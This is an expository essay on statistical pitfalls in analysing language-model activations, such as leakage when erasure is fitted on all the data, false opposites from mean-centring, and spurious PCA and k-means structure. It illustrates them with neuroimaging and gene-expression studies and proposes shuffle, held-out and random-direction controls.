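Analysts often check an erasure by training a classifier on some texts and testing it on the rest. This check is misleading if they fitted the erasure on all the texts. Suppose subtracting topic means has given legal texts and recipes the same average on every coordinate. If the legal texts average 0.1 higher than the recipes on one coordinate in the 90% of texts used for training, they must average 0.9 lower in the other 10%. The classifier therefore learns a rule that is backwards for the test texts, and its accuracy falls below 50%.

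Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, found that preprocessing created structure in brain scans they were using to predict people's gender. Men have larger brains on average, so they regressed brain size out of the scans. When they did this for the whole dataset at once, many of the results were significantly worse than chance. In a simulation with 1,000 random features and a confound identical to the target, accuracy fell to 0%. When they fitted the regression only on the training data in each round of testing, accuracy was above chance for the real scans and at chance for the random features.

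In *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, More and colleagues also preferred fitting on the training data alone, but the four removal methods they tried gave mixed results when the data and confounds shifted between datasets. A leakage score well below chance doesn't show that erasure was unusually thorough, since a classifier might still recover the topic of new texts.

Snoek and colleagues also tried discarding people until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated. This removed 40% to 46% of the sample, yet predictions often improved. In a simulation chosen to show the effect clearly, performance rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The classifier misclassified 75% of the discarded examples but only 20% of those retained. The discarded examples were therefore mostly hard cases, and removing them made the groups look more distinct than they were.

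Dropping texts according to a numerical nuisance variable such as length could cause the same problem. Dropping them at random within each combination of topic and truth should avoid it, because the activations then don't affect which texts remain.

### Keeping group differences while removing a nuisance

An analyst with refusal labels might try to protect refusal by regressing activations on topic and refusal together, then subtracting only the estimated topic effect. Geneticists use a similar procedure to remove batch effects, which are differences caused by processing samples at different times or with different equipment. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences may lead to exaggerated confidence* (Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig, 2015) showed that the procedure can create false differences between groups when they are unevenly distributed across batches.

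The regression estimates the effect of refusal by comparing refusals and answers within each topic. The precision of a comparison between n₁ and n₂ texts is proportional to 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). This is 45 for 450 refusals and 50 answers, or 90 for both topics together. Someone who ignores topic when analysing the adjusted data compares 500 refusals with 500 answers, for which the formula gives 250, and so underestimates the variance of the difference by a factor of 2.8. Collecting more texts with the same imbalance doesn't change this factor, because both figures grow in proportion.

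If the activations contain only noise, with the usual variance of 0.25 in each of 1,000 coordinates, the difference between refusals and answers in the adjusted data will still have a length of about 1.7. The analyst would expect a length of only about 1.0 from chance. The real concept in the numerical model produces a length of 2, so the excess could easily look like a weak refusal direction.

Nygaard and colleagues ran the procedure on random numbers and found inflated evidence of group differences. They also reanalysed a published comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two drugs. When they removed batch effects first, 2,011 genes appeared to differ in activity, but when they instead included batch in the final statistical model, only 11 did. For a less unbalanced dataset, the figures were 1,003 and 377.

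The team behind the original drug comparison replied that its analysis had used different preprocessing and had counted two measurements per sample separately. The figure of 2,011 therefore comes from the reanalysis, not the original study, but the contrast with 11 still shows how much the order of the steps matters. Nygaard and colleagues say that a moderate imbalance need not be a concern. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls methods that handle batch within the final analysis "one-step". Standard PCA and k-means don't accept a nuisance variable as an input, so analysts of activations usually have to work in two steps, removing the variable's effect first.

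### Opposites created by subtracting a mean

Analysts who have computed a vector for each of several concepts often subtract the mean of these vectors to remove what the concepts share. This can make unrelated concepts look opposed. Let u₁ to u_K be K perpendicular vectors of length L, and let ū be their mean. The dot product of two centred vectors is

(uᵢ − ū) · (uⱼ − ū) = 0 − L²/K − L²/K + L²/K = −L²/K

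Each centred vector has a squared length of L² − L²/K, so the cosine similarity of any two is

−(L²/K) / (L² − L²/K) = −1/(K − 1)

| Number of concepts | Cosine similarity of every pair after centring |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.25 |
| 10 | −0.11 |
| 171 | −0.006 |

With only two concepts, subtracting the mean makes their vectors exact opposites, whatever the concepts are. With 171 emotions, as in the Anthropic study, the negative shift in cosine similarity is negligible. Five vectors of equal length end up with a cosine similarity of −0.25 between each pair, whether they start out perpendicular or with a similarity of 0.9, because subtracting the mean removes the part they share.

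Brain researchers have debated a similar problem for years. Functional MRI records a signal over time from many small volumes of the brain, called voxels. A 2005 study reported that the resting brain has two large networks whose activity fluctuates in opposite directions. Many studies of these networks first use global signal regression, which averages the signal over the whole brain and regresses that average out of every voxel.

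In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues argued in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations* that the regression itself could produce the negative correlations. After the regression, the signals from all the voxels add up to zero at every moment, so when one signal rises, the others together must fall by the same amount. Its covariances with the others therefore add up to less than zero, and its correlations with them centre on roughly zero, even if every correlation was positive before.

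With two simulated signals, the correlation after regression was −1 in all 1,000 trials. With three, the correlations of one signal with the other two added up to −1.02 on average, close to the −1 that the formula for centred vectors gives. In 12 resting volunteers, no more than 0.6% of voxels had a significant negative correlation with a chosen brain region before regression, compared with an average of 5.1% afterwards.

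In *Anticorrelations in resting state networks without global signal regression*, Chai, Nieto Castañón and colleagues (2012) tested whether the two networks still opposed each other without that step. They estimated noise from white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, where signals are unlikely to come from neural activity. When they removed at least three principal components of this noise from the scans of 15 people, all six of the expected regions still showed negative correlations. These were weaker than after global signal regression, which also produced a spurious negative correlation with part of the visual cortex. This suggests that some of the opposition is real, but that global signal regression exaggerates it and adds negative correlations that are not real.

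Murphy later wrote *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity MRI* (2017) with Fox, one of the method's main defenders. They agree that the method forces each person's results to contain both positive and negative values, but note that it doesn't determine where in the brain the negative values occur or whether they are consistent across people. A consistent pattern can therefore still be informative. Analysts of activations can likewise compare each cosine similarity among K centred concepts with −1/(K − 1) instead of zero. For five concepts, that baseline is −0.25, so a similarity of −0.8 still needs an explanation.

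### Components and clusters in any data

PCA and k-means return components and clusters for any dataset, including pure noise. For 1,000 texts and 1,000 noise coordinates that each have a variance of 0.25, random matrix theory predicts a variance of about 1.0 along the first component. This is four times the average because PCA picks the direction with the largest chance variation. With only 250 texts, the figure is about 2.25, well above the target concept's true variance of 1.25. A large first component is not enough to show that the data contain a concept.

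K-means with two clusters divides even a single round cloud of points in half. If the standard deviation along the line between the two centres is 0.5, the centres are 0.8 apart. The clusters also look separate in a plot that colours each point by its cluster, because the colours change at the k-means boundary.

In real activations, the largest source of variance left after removing topic and format may be something other than the target concept. If two language models generated the texts, for example, it may be the difference in their writing habits. Suppose these habits move the activations to 1.5 and −1.5 along a direction perpendicular to v. The variance along that direction is 2.5, twice that of the target concept, so PCA returns that direction first even if each model wrote equal numbers of true and false texts.

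The result is even more misleading if one generator wrote all the true texts and another wrote all the false ones. Splitting the texts by generator would then identify the true ones with 99.9% accuracy, even if the model being studied had no representation of truth. The generators' habits do affect the activations, so the clusters are real, but the concept the analyst reads into them is absent.

Removing variation caused by the source of the data doesn't guarantee that the clusters found afterwards will be meaningful. *Reassessment of Reliability and Reproducibility for Triple-Negative Breast Cancer Subtyping* describes tumour data in which each dataset formed its own cluster in a PCA plot. After the researchers removed batch effects across measurement platforms, the clusters they found were less stable.

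### Tests on data with no concept

An analyst can run the whole pipeline on data from which the concept is missing. For concept vectors, the analyst can shuffle the concept labels among the texts, compute new vectors and subtract their mean. If the cosine similarities between the new vectors are as negative as before, the centring explains them. For a component, the analyst can shuffle each coordinate separately across texts, which keeps each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations between coordinates. The first component of the shuffled data then shows how much variance a component can explain by chance. If a real component explains more, the data have some structure, but this test doesn't identify which concept the component represents.

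The best test for the two generators is to repeat the analysis on new text, with both asked to write only true statements. If the same two clusters appear, they can't represent truth.

Shuffling doesn't detect every problem. Hamdan and colleagues simulated a dataset in which removing a confound leaked information, but the ordinary shuffling test missed it. They detected the leak only when they shuffled the feature within each confound group, which preserved the relation between the feature and the confound. Shuffling topic labels is also uninformative in the refusal example, because it would make the three groups disappear, and that could happen whether or not they were real. A better test is to simulate a concept with only two positions, make it agree with topic for 90% of texts, and see whether the pipeline returns three groups.

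The analyst can use the same pipeline to test whether the corrected data still predict the nuisance variable. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, researchers corrected brain scans for sex and recruitment site, then tested whether the scans still predicted either one, using 1,000 random permutations to judge significance.

### Comparing different ways of removing variance

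Fitting the removal on one set of texts and analysing another avoids the false results that Snoek and colleagues found. It doesn't prevent the three groups in the refusal example, because topic and refusal are correlated in the new texts too. Looking at the raw activations helps with that problem. In them, the refused cooking requests lie among the other refusals along v, which shows that the extra groups came from the regression.

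Results with and without a preprocessing step can differ a great deal. *Network-Based Analysis Reveals Functional Connectivity Related to Internet Addiction Tendency* reports that only 22.91% of the brain connections found in a reanalysis without global signal regression overlapped with the original results. Murphy and Fox caution that a finding that disappears without the correction may still be real, because the nuisance signal may have been hiding it. Topic and format hide the target concept in the same way in the numerical model.

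If predictions improve after a nuisance variable is removed, the improvement is more suspicious when that variable correlates with the target, because removing it should usually make the target harder to predict. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports slightly better predictions of test scores after removing sex, age and education. The researchers concluded that the removal had leaked information about these variables into the predictions.

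To check whether a result depends on which directions the pipeline removes, the analyst can also remove random directions that change the activations by the same amount, as in the planted-concept test. The numerical model has a total variance of 264 across 1,000 coordinates, so an average direction has a variance of 0.264. Erasing topic removes 9.25, so the analyst must delete about 35 random directions to match it. Topic then keeps about 96% of its variance and remains the first component. If a cluster appears after both kinds of removal, erasing topic specifically didn't produce it.

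### Testing a direction by intervention

An analyst can test whether a model uses a direction by steering the model with it and checking whether the output changes. A truth direction should change which claims the model accepts, whereas a direction that separates two generators might change only the model's writing style. The analyst should also steer with random directions of the same length for comparison, because any large change to the activations can disrupt the output.

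A successful intervention is evidence that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not necessarily that the clusters along it are real. In the refusal example, PCA still finds v after residualising and removing format. Adding v would therefore change whether the model refuses, even though the regression created the three groups.

An intervention can also appear to confirm opposites that came from centring. With two concepts, the first centred vector is

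u₁ − (u₁ + u₂)/2 = (u₁ − u₂)/2

Adding the centred version of u₁ to the activations strengthens the first concept and directly subtracts part of the second, so the second will weaken even if the model treats the two as unrelated. An analyst can test whether the concepts are really opposed by adding the uncentred u₁ and measuring whether the second concept still weakens.
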